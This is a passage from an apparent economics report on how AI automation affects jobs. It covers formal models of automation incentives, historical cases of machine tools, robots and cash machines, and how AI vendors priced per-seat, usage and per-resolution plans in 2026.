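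The cost of fitting AI into the business also rises steadily as a firm automates more, from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. A firm acting alone automates 65 percent of its tasks, stopping when that cost reaches $65, which is its $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. By automating the extra 30 percent, they lose about three-quarters of the additional profit that automation could have brought them. Workers' total income falls to about 55 percent of its original level instead of 76 percent.

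Every firm can foresee this but has no reason to hold back, because its best choice is the same whatever the others do. Only a monopolist would take the whole loss of sales into account. Making the AI more productive widens the gap, because each firm hopes to take customers from rivals who are making the same investment. This conclusion is less comforting than the task model's, in which better machines were more likely to leave workers better off. But the two models measure different things, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that their welfare measure leaves out the benefit of lower prices.

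The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of their income workers spend with these firms. Few industries receive half of their own employees' pay. If the share were 1 percent, the seven firms would automate 69.9 percent of their tasks, only slightly more than the 69.3 percent that would be best for them. The argument is more plausible for an entire economy, where workers' spending goes to one firm or another and no firm is large enough to notice its own effect on demand. The argument also assumes that displaced workers lose income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the model would predict too little automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the problem as a structural vulnerability and say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed at which it would be visible in profits.

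### Why automation can be self-fulfilling

In the layoff trap, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do. By contrast, *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a firm that would keep its staff if it expected other firms to do the same. The title refers to an older theory in which factories become profitable only if many open at once, because each factory's wages create customers for the others.

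In the model, all the service firms in a region, such as a city, use the same AI. Some keep a full team to work alongside it, and others replace part of the team with it. A full team delivers better work and uses less AI per dollar of sales, but the firm must pay salaries even when business is slow, while it pays for AI only when there is a job to do. Workers also spend part of their salaries in the region, while payments for AI go to a developer elsewhere.

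A firm gains from keeping its full team when:

(extra share of each sales dollar kept with a full team) × (sales) > (payroll that automation would save)

Suppose a full team costs $100,000 and automation would save half of that. AI usage costs a firm with a full team 10 percent of its sales and an automated firm 31 percent. Each firm sells $200,000 a year to customers outside the region. Workers spend half of their pay on local services, and the firms' owners live outside the region. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

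If every firm keeps its team, each has sales of $250,000 and a profit of $125,000. A firm that automated alone would earn $122,500, so none does. If every firm automates, local workers have less to spend, and sales fall to $225,000 per firm. Each firm's profit is then $105,250, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn $102,500. Either situation can last because no firm gains by switching alone, although every firm earns more in the first.

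Firms in the model reorganize at different times, so their expectations can determine whether the region ends up with teams or automation. If firms looked only at current profit, they would rebuild their teams when more than about 52 percent of firms in the region still had them, and automate otherwise. Firms that look ahead may do either from the same starting point, depending on whether they expect the local market to grow or shrink. An improvement in AI that works unattended raises the threshold, which could tip the region into automation even though all the firms would still earn more by keeping their teams.

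Even when owners live in the region and spend some of the payroll savings there, the payments for AI usage still leave. The model is therefore more convincing for a city than for a country with large AI developers of its own, where much of that money becomes domestic income.

The trap may also arise only in a narrow range of cases. In the example, automation must replace between about 47.5 and 52.5 percent of the team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates, regardless of what it expects other firms to do. If the difference in AI usage were 5 percent of sales instead of 21, the range would be about a third of a percentage point wide. Self-fulfilling automation is therefore possible in this model, but only if AI bills take a large part of revenue.

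### Why accuracy is expensive, and why a shared vendor changes the result

The last of the four models has no shared customers and no unpriced cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, look at one firm deciding how accurate an AI system to build for one task. The firm chooses the accuracy, *a*, that makes its total cost as low as possible:

total cost = labor cost × (1 − *d* × *r*(*a*)) + AI cost(*a*)

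Here *d* is the part of the task that AI could do, and *r*(*a*) is the fraction of that part's labor that a system of accuracy *a* saves. The saving is estimated by measuring how much uncertainty the AI removes. In radiology, for example, a system might shorten a long list of possible findings, so the radiologist needs less time to choose among them.

The labor saved grows roughly in line with the uncertainty removed, but the cost of accuracy rises much faster because each addition of training data, computing or model size brings a smaller improvement than the last. A firm may therefore automate most of a task cheaply but keep people for the rest because they cost less than automating it, even if full automation is technically possible.

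That changes when one vendor builds the system for many firms. In the following invented example, each firm spends $100,000 a year on a task that AI could do entirely. Building the system has an annual cost, and running it costs nothing.

| Labor saved | Cost of building the system | Net saving for a firm that builds its own | Net saving per firm when 50 firms share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $59,600 |
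| 90% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $88,800 |
| 100% | $200,000 | −$100,000 | $96,000 |

A single firm does best with the cheapest system, keeping people for 40 percent of the work, while the 50 firms together do best with full automation.

To apply the model to real jobs, Li and colleagues estimated costs for 420 tasks that computer vision could help with, in 263 occupations, and surveyed 3,778 people with expert knowledge of the work. When each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When firms share a system, that percentage rises sharply, and firms that adopt the system usually automate the large majority of the task.

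The paper concludes that partial automation will often last, but its result for shared systems makes that less certain, because most firms buy AI instead of building it. Ide and Talamàs cite a survey of about 100 Fortune 500 companies in which 94 percent used existing general-purpose models and 6 percent were creating specialized ones. A buyer may still have to pay to adapt a model to its own work, which would preserve some of the advantage of keeping people. The paper's estimates cover only computer vision, and its economic model leaves out new tasks and any quality above what people achieve.

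### Where the seller's choices come in

None of these four models includes a developer that chooses between building a copilot and building an agent. Ide and Talamàs take the AI's autonomy as given and let competition set the AI's price. In the layoff trap model, firms choose how much to automate, at a cost that no seller sets. In the model of partial automation, the buyer chooses how accurate the AI is. Only Banerjee and Wang include a developer with costs and revenue. That developer trains a model if it expects its margin on usage to cover the cost of training. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson discuss developers' choices at length, but without a formal model.

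In the layoff trap, as at the support firm, a seller's charge for each automated task would weaken the incentive to automate, but a flat fee would not. If the seller in the example added a $30 charge per automated task, the seven firms would automate 35 percent of their tasks instead of 65 percent.

Banerjee and Wang reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, the price of AI usage has no effect on whether a firm keeps its team. A higher price raises the firm's costs, but it also raises costs for competitors that use the same AI without a specialized team, so the firm can charge its own customers proportionately more. A fixed fee that only automated firms pay does affect the decision. In the regional example, a fee of $5,000 a year would make it profitable for a single firm to rebuild its team, and universal automation would no longer sustain itself.

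The models disagree because they treat competition differently. Firms can pass a higher AI price on to customers in Banerjee and Wang's model, but not in the layoff trap model. The effect of a price metric on staffing may therefore depend as much on the market the buyer sells in as on the metric, which the example of a single support firm could not show.

The model of partial automation also suggests how a profit-seeking vendor might choose its design. If the vendor in the table could charge each customer nearly as much as that customer saves on labor, then with 50 customers it would earn the most from the system that replaces all the labor. With fewer than 14, the last 10 percent of accuracy would cost more than it brought in, and the vendor would earn more by selling a system that still needed people.

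## How earlier machines were designed and sold

The formal models don't include a maker that chooses between replacing a worker and assisting one. Engineers at General Electric (GE) had roughly that choice in the 1940s, when they set out to automate machine tools, the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. Machine tools, industrial robots and cash machines have been in use long enough for economists to measure what happened to jobs. Those measurements give some idea of how much the makers' designs mattered and how much depended on buyers and costs.

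### Two ways to automate a lathe

A machinist runs a conventional machine tool by hand, turning wheels and levers while watching and listening to the cut. GE's "record-playback" system, which its engineers demonstrated in 1947, recorded those movements on magnetic tape while a machinist made the first part. The machine then played back the tape to make identical parts, accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Numerical control, which the Michigan manufacturer John Parsons proposed and engineers at MIT developed for the US Air Force, did not need a machinist to make a first part. Instead, a programmer turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the tool's path, and then into coded instructions on a tape.

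The choice between record-playback and numerical control affects the number of jobs less than it appears to. For a batch of 50 brackets, record-playback needs a machinist to make the first one, while numerical control needs a programmer instead. With either method, the other 49 mostly need someone to load and watch the machine. One GE manager described record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and its promoters saw the use of lower-paid, less skilled operators as its main advantage. Record-playback left the skilled work with machinists, but GE also saw it as a way for factories to need fewer of them.

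Numerical control won out over record-playback, and the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred it because it took control of production away from machinists. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, reports that GE started its project around the time of a 1946 strike that closed all its US plants, and that machinists led the union. Machinists who set a machine's speed can also hold down its output, and Bethlehem Steel had complained to GE that its operators decided how many steel rolls to finish in a day. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told Noble that record-playback left speeds and output to the machinist, while numerical control put them "in the hands of management".

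The book also gives more ordinary reasons. GE's system introduced small errors in both recording and playback. It could not yet play a tape faster than the machinist had worked, and the engineers ran out of money to improve it. GE also dealt only with machine tool builders, so small workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it.

The Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex for anyone to cut by hand. Noble (1979) estimates in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. In 1955, when only one complete machine existed, the Air Force committed to paying for more than 100 in its contractors' factories. Builders competed to meet its specifications and had no incentive to make cheaper machines.

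Noble acknowledges these reasons, and says he emphasizes control because it is "the aspect most often left out of such stories". That is a good reason to write about it, but it doesn't show that control mattered more than the subsidy. Much of his evidence about motives also comes from interviews some thirty years after the events. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, describes a divided response to the book. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would be a classic, David Brody accused it of "dogmatism", and Merritt Roe Smith thought it neglected economic explanations. Numerical control would probably have been adopted even if managers had trusted their machinists, because one large buyer set the specifications and paid for the machines.

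### What happened in the workshops

Managers expected numerical control to let them hire less skilled operators, but by Noble's account it mostly didn't. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone who understood the work had to step in. Many manufacturers put unskilled people on the machines but soon had to upgrade the jobs. Operators also kept limiting output, often by turning a dial to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed speed.

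Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, followed 57 machining jobs in the US machinery industry and found that, over 30 years, the spread of numerical control reduced average skill by 1 percent or not at all, depending on the measure. But an average can hide changes in particular jobs. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment visited firms in the 1980s and found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one.

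Small workshops may have had a better experience. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, president of a company in the field, wrote that the change never seemed to succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. Kuttner believed small shops owned about 90 percent of the machines. In reply, the journalist James Fallows cited a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of them.

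Two factories with the same types of machine could organize the work quite differently. By the late 1970s, manufacturers were selling machines with computer numerical control (CNC), which stores the program in a small computer at the machine. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely rewrote them. Noble attributes this to a powerful local union, which had a formal say in new computer systems, and a national union that had hired its own researchers to study them. The factories differed in other ways too, but the machines' design can't explain why managers locked the controls at only one of them.

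In other cases, the design did matter. Noble cites a 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, which found that machinists kept their pay scale and their control of the whole job only on machines with record-playback or plugboards. Workers could program both on the shop floor. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2004) reports in *Nationale Entwicklungspfade der Fertigungstechnik* that until the 1970s, the controls American companies built generally gave operators no way to program at the machine, while those from West German companies automated less and let operators intervene.

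Hirsch-Kreinsen attributes this difference to each country's industries and research institutions, and argues that Noble's emphasis on managerial control explains much less once Germany is included in the comparison. Makers could evidently build for either the shop floor or the programming office, but their choice seems to have depended heavily on which factories they expected to supply.

### Cheaper machines and fewer production jobs

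The first American numerically controlled machines were too expensive for most factories. In the 1960s, Japanese makers left out the sensors that checked the tool's position and accepted lower precision. This made the machines affordable outside the aircraft industry, so it probably affected more workers than the rejection of record-playback did.

*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) estimates how US metal industries changed as machine tools switched to CNC. It measures each industry's exposure using the mix of tools the industry used in 1958 and how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exports of each tool switched to CNC. Industries that relied on lathes were more exposed than those that relied on grinding machines, which were harder to automate. The table shows the changes associated with a 10-point rise in exposure,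 about the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990.

| Outcome in the industry | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Output value per worker | +9% |
| Total employment | −6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Production workers | −11% |
| Workers with no education beyond high school | −14% to −21% |
| College graduates | +19% |
| Non-union jobs | −15% |
| Union jobs | No clear change |

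These estimates cover only seven broad industries, and some depend on which ones the economists include. The gain for college graduates disappears when they exclude the precision instruments industry, but the fall in production jobs remains in all their checks.

Places with more exposed industries lost metalworking jobs but gained about as many elsewhere, mainly in other kinds of manufacturing, so overall employment barely changed. Union members may have kept their jobs because unions slowed the arrival of the machines or bargained for guarantees. Boustan and colleagues suspect the guarantees were the reason but can't separate the two explanations. Their study compares CNC with hand-operated tools, so it can't show whether record-playback would have preserved more jobs.

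### Robots in a worker's place

Unimation, which made the first successful industrial robots, sold a programmable arm that could take a worker's place at an existing machine. General Motors installed the first one in New Jersey in 1961, where it lifted red-hot door handles and other parts from a die-casting press and dropped them into cooling liquid. People further along the line still trimmed and polished the parts. The Henry Ford's museum record, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, describes the robots as suited to difficult, dangerous or monotonous tasks. Unimation also seems to have sold them on economic grounds, judging by the title of a later brochure in the same museum, *Diecasting, Unimate Robots and Economics*.

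A buyer can compare a robot with a worker's wage by dividing the robot's price by the hours it works. The first Unimate cost $25,000, according to Assembly's *Happy Big 5-0, Robot*. In a hypothetical factory running two 40-hour shifts a week, 50 weeks a year, for eight years, it would have cost about 78 cents an hour, before repairs, power and programming. On one shift, it would have cost about $1.56. A robot therefore suited a busy factory best, because the buyer could lay off a worker when production stopped but still had to pay for the robot.

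*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect of robots on US employment by comparing local labor markets. It calculated each area's exposure to robots from how much robot use had grown in each industry and which industries local people worked in. This method avoids comparing factories that bought robots with factories that didn't, because those factories might have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

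According to *Robots and Jobs*, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a population of 100,000 with 60,000 people in work, that would mean 60 more robots and 200 fewer jobs, or about three jobs lost per robot. The areas most exposed to robots had not followed a different trend from other areas before 1990. In an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the effect of robots was distinct from the effects of offshoring and of imports from China and Mexico.

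Boustan and colleagues report that studies in Germany and Japan found no effect on employment or a positive one, and note that both countries had stronger unions and labor protections. Studies of individual firms also often find that firms hire more people after buying robots. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American result, since a firm that automates may grow by taking customers from rivals that then cut jobs. But research in the Netherlands found that automation displaced workers even at the firms that adopted it.

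Factories in all these countries used robots to do work that people had done, so the basic choice to build robots that replace workers can't explain why the results differed. Labor protections might explain it, but so might the countries' industries and export markets. None of these studies compares Unimation's design with a robot built to assist the same worker.

### Cash machines and the teller's job

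A cash machine lets bank customers serve themselves. Like Fin, it is designed to substitute for staff, yet the number of US tellers did not fall much for decades after banks began installing the machines.

Banks bought cash machines to serve more customers as well as to save on wages. *Moths to the Flame* describes how Citibank, which held less than 5 percent of retail deposits in 1977, spent more than $250 million on about 500 cash machines. It wanted to lower the cost of each transaction so that it could serve more customers with small balances. Its market share had more than doubled by 1982, though the machines may not have been the only reason.

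In an article for the International Monetary Fund, Bessen describes the growth in bank branches and a change in tellers' work. Handling cash became less important, and tellers who knew their customers could help sell them other financial products.

The new branches may not fully explain why teller numbers held up. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* reports that the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent, while the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13. Urban branches would therefore have employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in total. Yet Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarizes Bessen's data as showing that teller numbers held steady or rose slightly. Something else, such as growth outside cities, may have added tellers. Banks might also have opened many of the new branches even if there had been no cash machines,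 because the economy was growing and US lawmakers were lifting old limits on where banks could operate.

Sources also disagree about how many tellers banks employed, which makes the popular story less certain. *Moths to the Flame* says that American banks cut almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, more than a third of the total. That would have left fewer than 360,000, and the number would have had to grow by at least two-thirds to reach the roughly 600,000 that the Ford School reports for 2010. Bessen's figures seem more plausible, but he had to assemble them from scattered sources.

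Teller numbers fell after 2010, following the spread of mobile banking, which a 2003 law had helped by making it possible for customers to deposit checks by phone. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reports that the US had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007. Banks had therefore kept most of their branches but needed fewer tellers in each. The cash machine still did much the same job as before, so its design can't explain the fall.

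### What carries over to software

The locked controls at Lynn resemble the approval setting in HubSpot's Breeze, which the buyer can also change. But AI developers can redesign such settings more easily than machine makers could. Makers of early numerical controls wired the functions into the hardware, while Hirsch-Kreinsen notes that CNC makers could alter them through software. A developer that hosts its product online can change the default for all its customers at once, including those who bought it years ago.

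An early design can still become entrenched despite this flexibility. The Air Force promoted a programming language called APT, which could describe very complex parts but needed large computers and skilled programmers. Noble says that making APT the industry standard held back simpler languages for a decade, including some that might have suited small workshops. An AI vendor could rewrite its agent in weeks, but customers might already have built their procedures, contracts and staffing around the old one.

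Machines also spread slowly because each one cost money and factories kept it for years. CNC models rose from 25 to 95 percent of Japan's lathe exports between 1975 and 1985, but only 38 percent of the aircraft industry's tools had switched by 1990, by Boustan and colleagues' measure. Workers had time to retrain, and more workers in exposed industries went back to college. A company that wants a second Unimate has to buy another arm, whereas a software agent that handles one support queue can often handle another for little more than the cost of running the model.

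Metalworkers who lost their jobs could also move to factories that worked with wood and plastics. These materials were harder to machine automatically, so CNC took decades longer to reach those factories, and employment there grew as metalworking jobs disappeared. Language models are already used across many kinds of office work, so a support employee who loses a job to an AI agent may find other employers considering the same software instead of hiring.

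## What AI companies charge for in 2026

A factory bought its Unimate outright, but AI companies bill monthly and can change what they charge for without changing the product. The imaginary support firm could choose between paying per seat and paying per resolution, but real price lists seldom offer such a clear choice.

Gupta recorded how companies priced 75 AI products on their public web pages on September 16 and 17, 2026. Fifty-two of the products come from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic count twice because each sells both an API and a consumer app. Another 14 are cloud platforms that sell AI services. Gupta picked the other nine, including Fin, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, for their unusual pricing and left them out of the percentages.

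### Seven pricing types

Many products come in several plans, so Gupta classified each product by the plan a typical customer would buy without a salesperson. The table covers the 14 cloud platforms and the 29 products from AI companies that had a public price.

| Pricing type | How it works | AI companies | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | A flat fee covers a limited amount of use | 16 | 2 |
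| Metered usage | The customer pays afterwards for each unit used | 7 | 11 |
| Prepaid credits | The customer buys a balance and draws it down | 2 | 0 |
| Seat plus usage | A fee per person includes an allowance, and further use costs extra | 2 | 0 |
| Flat seat | A fee per person, with no meter | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | A fee when an agreed result occurs | 1 | 0 |
| Capacity credits | The customer buys the seller's own units, which each service uses up at a published rate | 0 | 1 |

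Subscriptions with a quota, such as Anthropic's consumer plans for Claude, make up 55 percent of the AI companies' visible prices. In August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits aimed at heavy users of Claude Code, and subscribers to its Max plan could buy more usage at API rates. A Max subscriber might therefore pay a usage charge on top of the flat fee, but only in busy months.

Quota subscriptions are similar to "seat plus usage" pricing. Gupta uses the seat label when customers buy seats first and add usage to them, and the quota label when their use draws on an allowance that resets each period. Nine of the 75 products could reasonably carry a different label. Quota subscriptions make up between 41 and 65 percent of the AI companies' visible prices, depending on how one classifies those nine and which product lines one counts, but they are the most common type in every version.

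Gupta classified the products alone, then had a second person classify 15 of them, chosen at random. Four of the 15 had no public price, and the two coders agreed on eight of the other 11. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52. That is modest, and 11 products are too few to show that the remaining classifications are reliable. The three disagreements concerned Notion, Vercel and Salesforce's Agentforce, which each combine several ways of charging. The coders didn't dispute any of the prices, but they picked different parts of the same offer as the main one.

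Gupta works at Stripe, which sells billing software and benefits if pricing looks complicated. The paper also recommends features for such software. Gupta did the research in a personal capacity, left Stripe out of the sample and used only public pages, so anyone can check a particular price. Outsiders can't yet check the full set of classifications, because Gupta needs Stripe's written approval to publish the data.

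A bigger gap is that 23 of the 52 products from AI companies (44 percent) have no public price. Twelve of them invite visitors to book a demo or contact sales. Contracts for the 23 products may resemble the published ones, or they may depend much more on results. The deals that PYMNTS described, in which some OpenAI customers pay only when the AI succeeds, wouldn't appear on a price page either. Gupta cites a survey of 148 start-up founders in which 24 percent mentioned outcome pricing, while just one of the 29 visible prices is based on outcomes. Founders may overstate their use of outcome pricing, and the survey covers younger companies, but outcome pricing could well be more common than public pages suggest.

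The data also can't show whether per-seat pricing is disappearing. Gupta checked archived price pages from 2023, 2024 and 2025 as well, but only seven companies had readable prices on all four dates, and only one of those changed its type of pricing. Gupta also traced ten established software companies that added AI to older products, and they mostly added a new charge on top of the existing subscription.

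### Why outcome prices cluster in customer support

Sierra, which sells customer service agents, is the only AI company that states it charges by outcome, though it doesn't publish the amount. The hand-picked group includes three more outcome-priced products, from Fin, Zendesk and Salesforce, all of them also for customer support. Salesforce's Agentforce is a doubtful case because one of its pricing options is a charge per conversation, which needn't depend on whether the customer got any help.

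According to Gupta, a seller can bill for a result only if both sides can observe it, attribute it to the product and check it afterwards. Support conversations meet these conditions unusually well because they take place in software that keeps every message, and the record usually shows whether an employee took part. If the buyer disputes a charge, both sides can reread the conversation. The cases are also small and numerous, so a wrong charge costs about a dollar.

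A coding assistant is much harder to bill this way. An engineer accepts some suggestions and rewrites others, and then a colleague reviews the code. If the new feature brings in customers six months later, nobody can say how much the assistant contributed. The seller can count seats, tokens or requests, but there is no obvious event to charge for. Gupta thinks sellers might next charge for code reviews or completed work tickets, because these at least leave a clear record.

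Gupta drew the rule from only four products and picked three of them because of how they charge. Sales software already offers partial exceptions. In April 2026, HubSpot began charging $1 for each potential customer that its Prospecting Agent recommends contacting. Fin charges $9.99 when it finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria. Both companies charge for an event that their own software records, before anyone knows whether the prospect will buy anything, so these prices fit Gupta's explanation even though they fall outside customer support.

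It is hard to tell whether pricing affects staffing. A task is easiest to bill by result when the AI does it from start to finish, because no employee contributed to the result. Those are also the tasks where an employer can most easily do without the employee. Companies that buy outcome-priced products might therefore have smaller teams even if the pricing had no influence.

### What counts as a resolution

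Intercom is now called Fin, after its agent, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company on September 10. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a price of $0.99, which was still current in mid-October, according to Macha. HubSpot has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April, and its *Understand the customer agent* defines "resolved." Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, started charging on December 3 under the terms in its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*.

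Zendesk's prices are harder to determine. The company is moving customers from a charge for each fully automated resolution to a dollar allowance that they spend on several tiers of resolution, and the prices in its public examples are placeholders. Abbas (2026), writing for Macha, gives $1.50 per resolution for those a customer commits to in advance and $2.00 for others, as of late November.

| Seller | List price per resolution | What the seller counts as a resolution | Fees for 30,000 a month |
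|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent gives a sourced answer or takes an action, and the customer doesn't ask for a person within 72 hours | $15,000 |
| Atlassian | $1.00, falling to $0.85 in the largest annual packs | A language model judges the request resolved, and the agent hasn't passed it to staff | $25,500 |
| Fin | $0.99, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month | The customer confirms the answer or asks for no further help, which Fin assumes after 24 hours of silence | $29,700 |
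| Zendesk, by Abbas's figures | $1.50 or $2.00 | Several tiers, including cases that AI handled only in part | $45,000 or $60,000 |

The last column applies these prices to the imaginary support firm, leaving out seats and other fees. The most expensive option, at $60,000, costs four times as much as the cheapest, but less than half of the $135,300 in staff costs that the firm could save if its agent resolved only the easy cases.

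Under both Fin's and HubSpot's definitions, a conversation could count as resolved even though the customer gave up and phoned later, as happened at the support firm. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later month, but a phone call wouldn't cancel it. HubSpot finalizes the result after 72 hours, so a later complaint doesn't change it.

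If an employee notices a wrong answer and steps in before the customer asks for a person, Fin still charges, because the customer got an answer and didn't ask for more help. HubSpot also doesn't count the handover unless the customer asked for it. With either seller, the buyer pays for both the AI resolution and the employee's time.

These definitions also affect the resolution rates that sellers publish. Salesforce reports an average resolution rate of 76 percent for Fin, and HubSpot reports 65 percent for its own agent. Both figures can include customers who gave up. The companies also define a resolution differently, so the gap doesn't show which agent is better.

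Zendesk says its new tiers include cases that AI resolved only in part, which its older reports left out. If it also charges for them, it will bill both partly and fully resolved cases as "resolutions" and, unlike a seller with a strict outcome price, earn money from assisting employees as well as from replacing their work.

### Seats and meters on the same bill

Most of these sellers also charge for each employee who uses the software. Zendesk describes its pricing as "primarily seat-based", and Abbas puts its seats at $19 to $169 a month. A team of 20 that uses Fin inside the helpdesk sold by Fin's maker, gives everyone Copilot and gets 2,000 outcomes a month would pay at least $580 for helpdesk seats, $700 for Copilot and $1,980 for outcomes. About 39 percent of that bill depends on the number of staff and the rest on the number of outcomes. The company also sells credits at one cent each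 for Operator, an agent that helps managers run the support department, and charges for text messages and phone calls by use.

AI companies use credits to charge for different things. HubSpot bills each resolution as 50 credits, so a customer who pays in credits may be paying for outcomes. Atlassian's credits for Rovo, its AI assistant, measure usage. According to Atlassian's *How Rovo credits work*, a basic request uses 10 credits regardless of the answer's quality, and extra credits cost one cent each.

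Atlassian's seats include a shared monthly allowance of credits. A company with 100 people on Jira's Standard plan gets 2,500, enough for 250 basic requests, or two or three per person. Search, short summaries and rewriting stay free. Atlassian explains the new charges by arguing that the number of seats doesn't reflect all the value AI adds to software. But its *UBP FAQs* says that customers will still pay for seats as before, and that most won't exceed their allowances.

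Because the allowance grows with the number of seats, a company that cuts staff also loses some of its included AI, but the loss is tiny compared with an employee's pay. On the Standard plan of Atlassian's Service Collection, a package for service teams, each seat includes 250 credits, which would cost $2.50 to replace. The imaginary support firm pays each employee $4,000 a month.

Spending limits could matter more, at least for a while. Atlassian stops its customer service AI agent after 25,000 pay-as-you-go resolutions a month unless the customer changes the limit, and new requests then go to human staff. If the support firm bought its 30,000 resolutions this way and forgot about the limit, its employees would handle 5,000 more cases, the monthly work of about eight people. The firm would presumably raise the limit as soon as it noticed, because the additional resolutions would cost $5,000,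 while eight employees cost more than $32,000.

Sellers also differ in whether they charge separately for assistance. HubSpot's agent can draft replies for support staff to edit and send without using credits, and the customer pays extra only when the agent deals with the public itself. Fin charges per person for its Copilot. A HubSpot customer could therefore let its staff try AI drafts at no extra cost, while a Fin customer would pay more for the same trial. That could influence how a company starts using AI, though neither seller has published evidence that it does.

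Microsoft and GitHub, which sell the two best-known copilots, both still charge per seat. Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2023 as an add-on at $30 per user per month. By September 2026, according to Gupta, it was selling plans with Copilot built in for $18 to $32 per user, which Gupta treats as flat per-seat fees. GitHub Copilot also has a fee per person, but in June 2025 GitHub began to meter what it calls premium requests. Each seat includes a monthly allowance of these requests and any beyond it cost extra, so the bills for two programmers with the same seat can differ considerably.

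### What price lists can tell us

Price lists show which units sellers offer, which features cost extra and what the seller counts as success. They don't show what large customers pay after negotiation, which plans sell best or how many people those customers employ. They also suggest that the usual contrast between per-seat and per-task pricing is too simple, since Zendesk's customers and Fin's may both pay for seats and for resolutions. A study comparing the two groups wouldn't know how much of each customer's spending went to each. It would need the actual bills, or at least the share of each bill that rises with the number of staff.

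A change in one seller's prices might be more useful, because the product and the customers stay roughly the same. One promising case is HubSpot, which switched in April 2026 from charging $1.00 for every conversation its agent handled to $0.50 for every conversation the agent resolved. But at HubSpot's own resolution rate of 65 percent, the switch also cut the bill for 1,000 conversations from $1,000 to $325, so any effect on staffing could come from charging per resolution or simply from the discount of about two-thirds.

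## What sellers promise about staffing

Sellers describe workplace AI mainly as an assistant that helps an employee or as a kind of employee, and both descriptions can fit the same product. A sales page shows what the seller wants a buyer to believe, but it is weak evidence of what happens after the sale.

### From copilot to coworker

When Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2023, it addressed the people who would use the product. It told them "you're always in control" because they would choose which suggestions to keep, change or discard (Microsoft, 2023). It also cited GitHub Copilot users, 88 percent of whom said they felt more productive and 74 percent of whom said they could focus on more satisfying tasks. Microsoft made no promise in the announcement about how many employees a customer would need.

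Two years later, Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) offered business leaders "digital labor", a phrase Salesforce also uses. In Microsoft's account, AI starts as an assistant. Agents then join teams as "digital colleagues", and eventually they run whole processes while people set the direction. Microsoft also advised leaders to work out a "human-agent ratio" for each role.

Companies can buy digital labor without employing fewer people. When Microsoft asked leaders which workforce strategies they were considering for the next 12 to 18 months, 45 percent chose keeping headcount and adding digital labor, 33 percent chose cutting headcount, and 32 percent chose increasing it. Leaders could pick several answers, and these were only plans, collected by a company that sells digital labor.

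OpenAI's pitch changed in a similar way. Goldman (2026) recalls in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* that OpenAI sold ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023 as a way to empower employees, whereas Frontier is more about automating workflows. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) invites customers to "hire AI coworkers" and compares setting them up to onboarding new staff. But the results it lists concern time and output, and it gives no customer's headcount. One manufacturer cut a production planning job from six weeks to a day, and salespeople at an investment company gained over 90 percent more time with customers. An executive at the insurer State Farm, quoted in the same announcement, describes Frontier as "better tools" for its people, which suggests that a company can think of the product as software even when OpenAI markets it as coworkers.

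### "Stop Hiring Humans"

Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, sells an AI sales representative called Ava that finds potential customers and writes to them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*, the company launched its billboard campaign in October 2024 and later took it to New York. Kowatek's *AI company trolls San Francisco with billboards saying "stop hiring humans"* reports Artisan's claims that Ava needs "no human input" and costs 96 percent less than hiring a person for the same role. But Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told BusinessCloud that Ava would act as "a co-pilot to the human when needed".

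Artisan received hundreds of death threats and hate messages, The Independent reports. In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, Carmichael-Jack (2026) writes that the billboards cost $2 million and brought in millions in annual revenue. Carmichael-Jack argues that the slogan was about a category of work, mainly mass emails and list-building, and that people should still make the sales calls. In August 2026, Artisan retired the slogan and started hiring its first human business development representative, a junior salesperson who looks for new customers.

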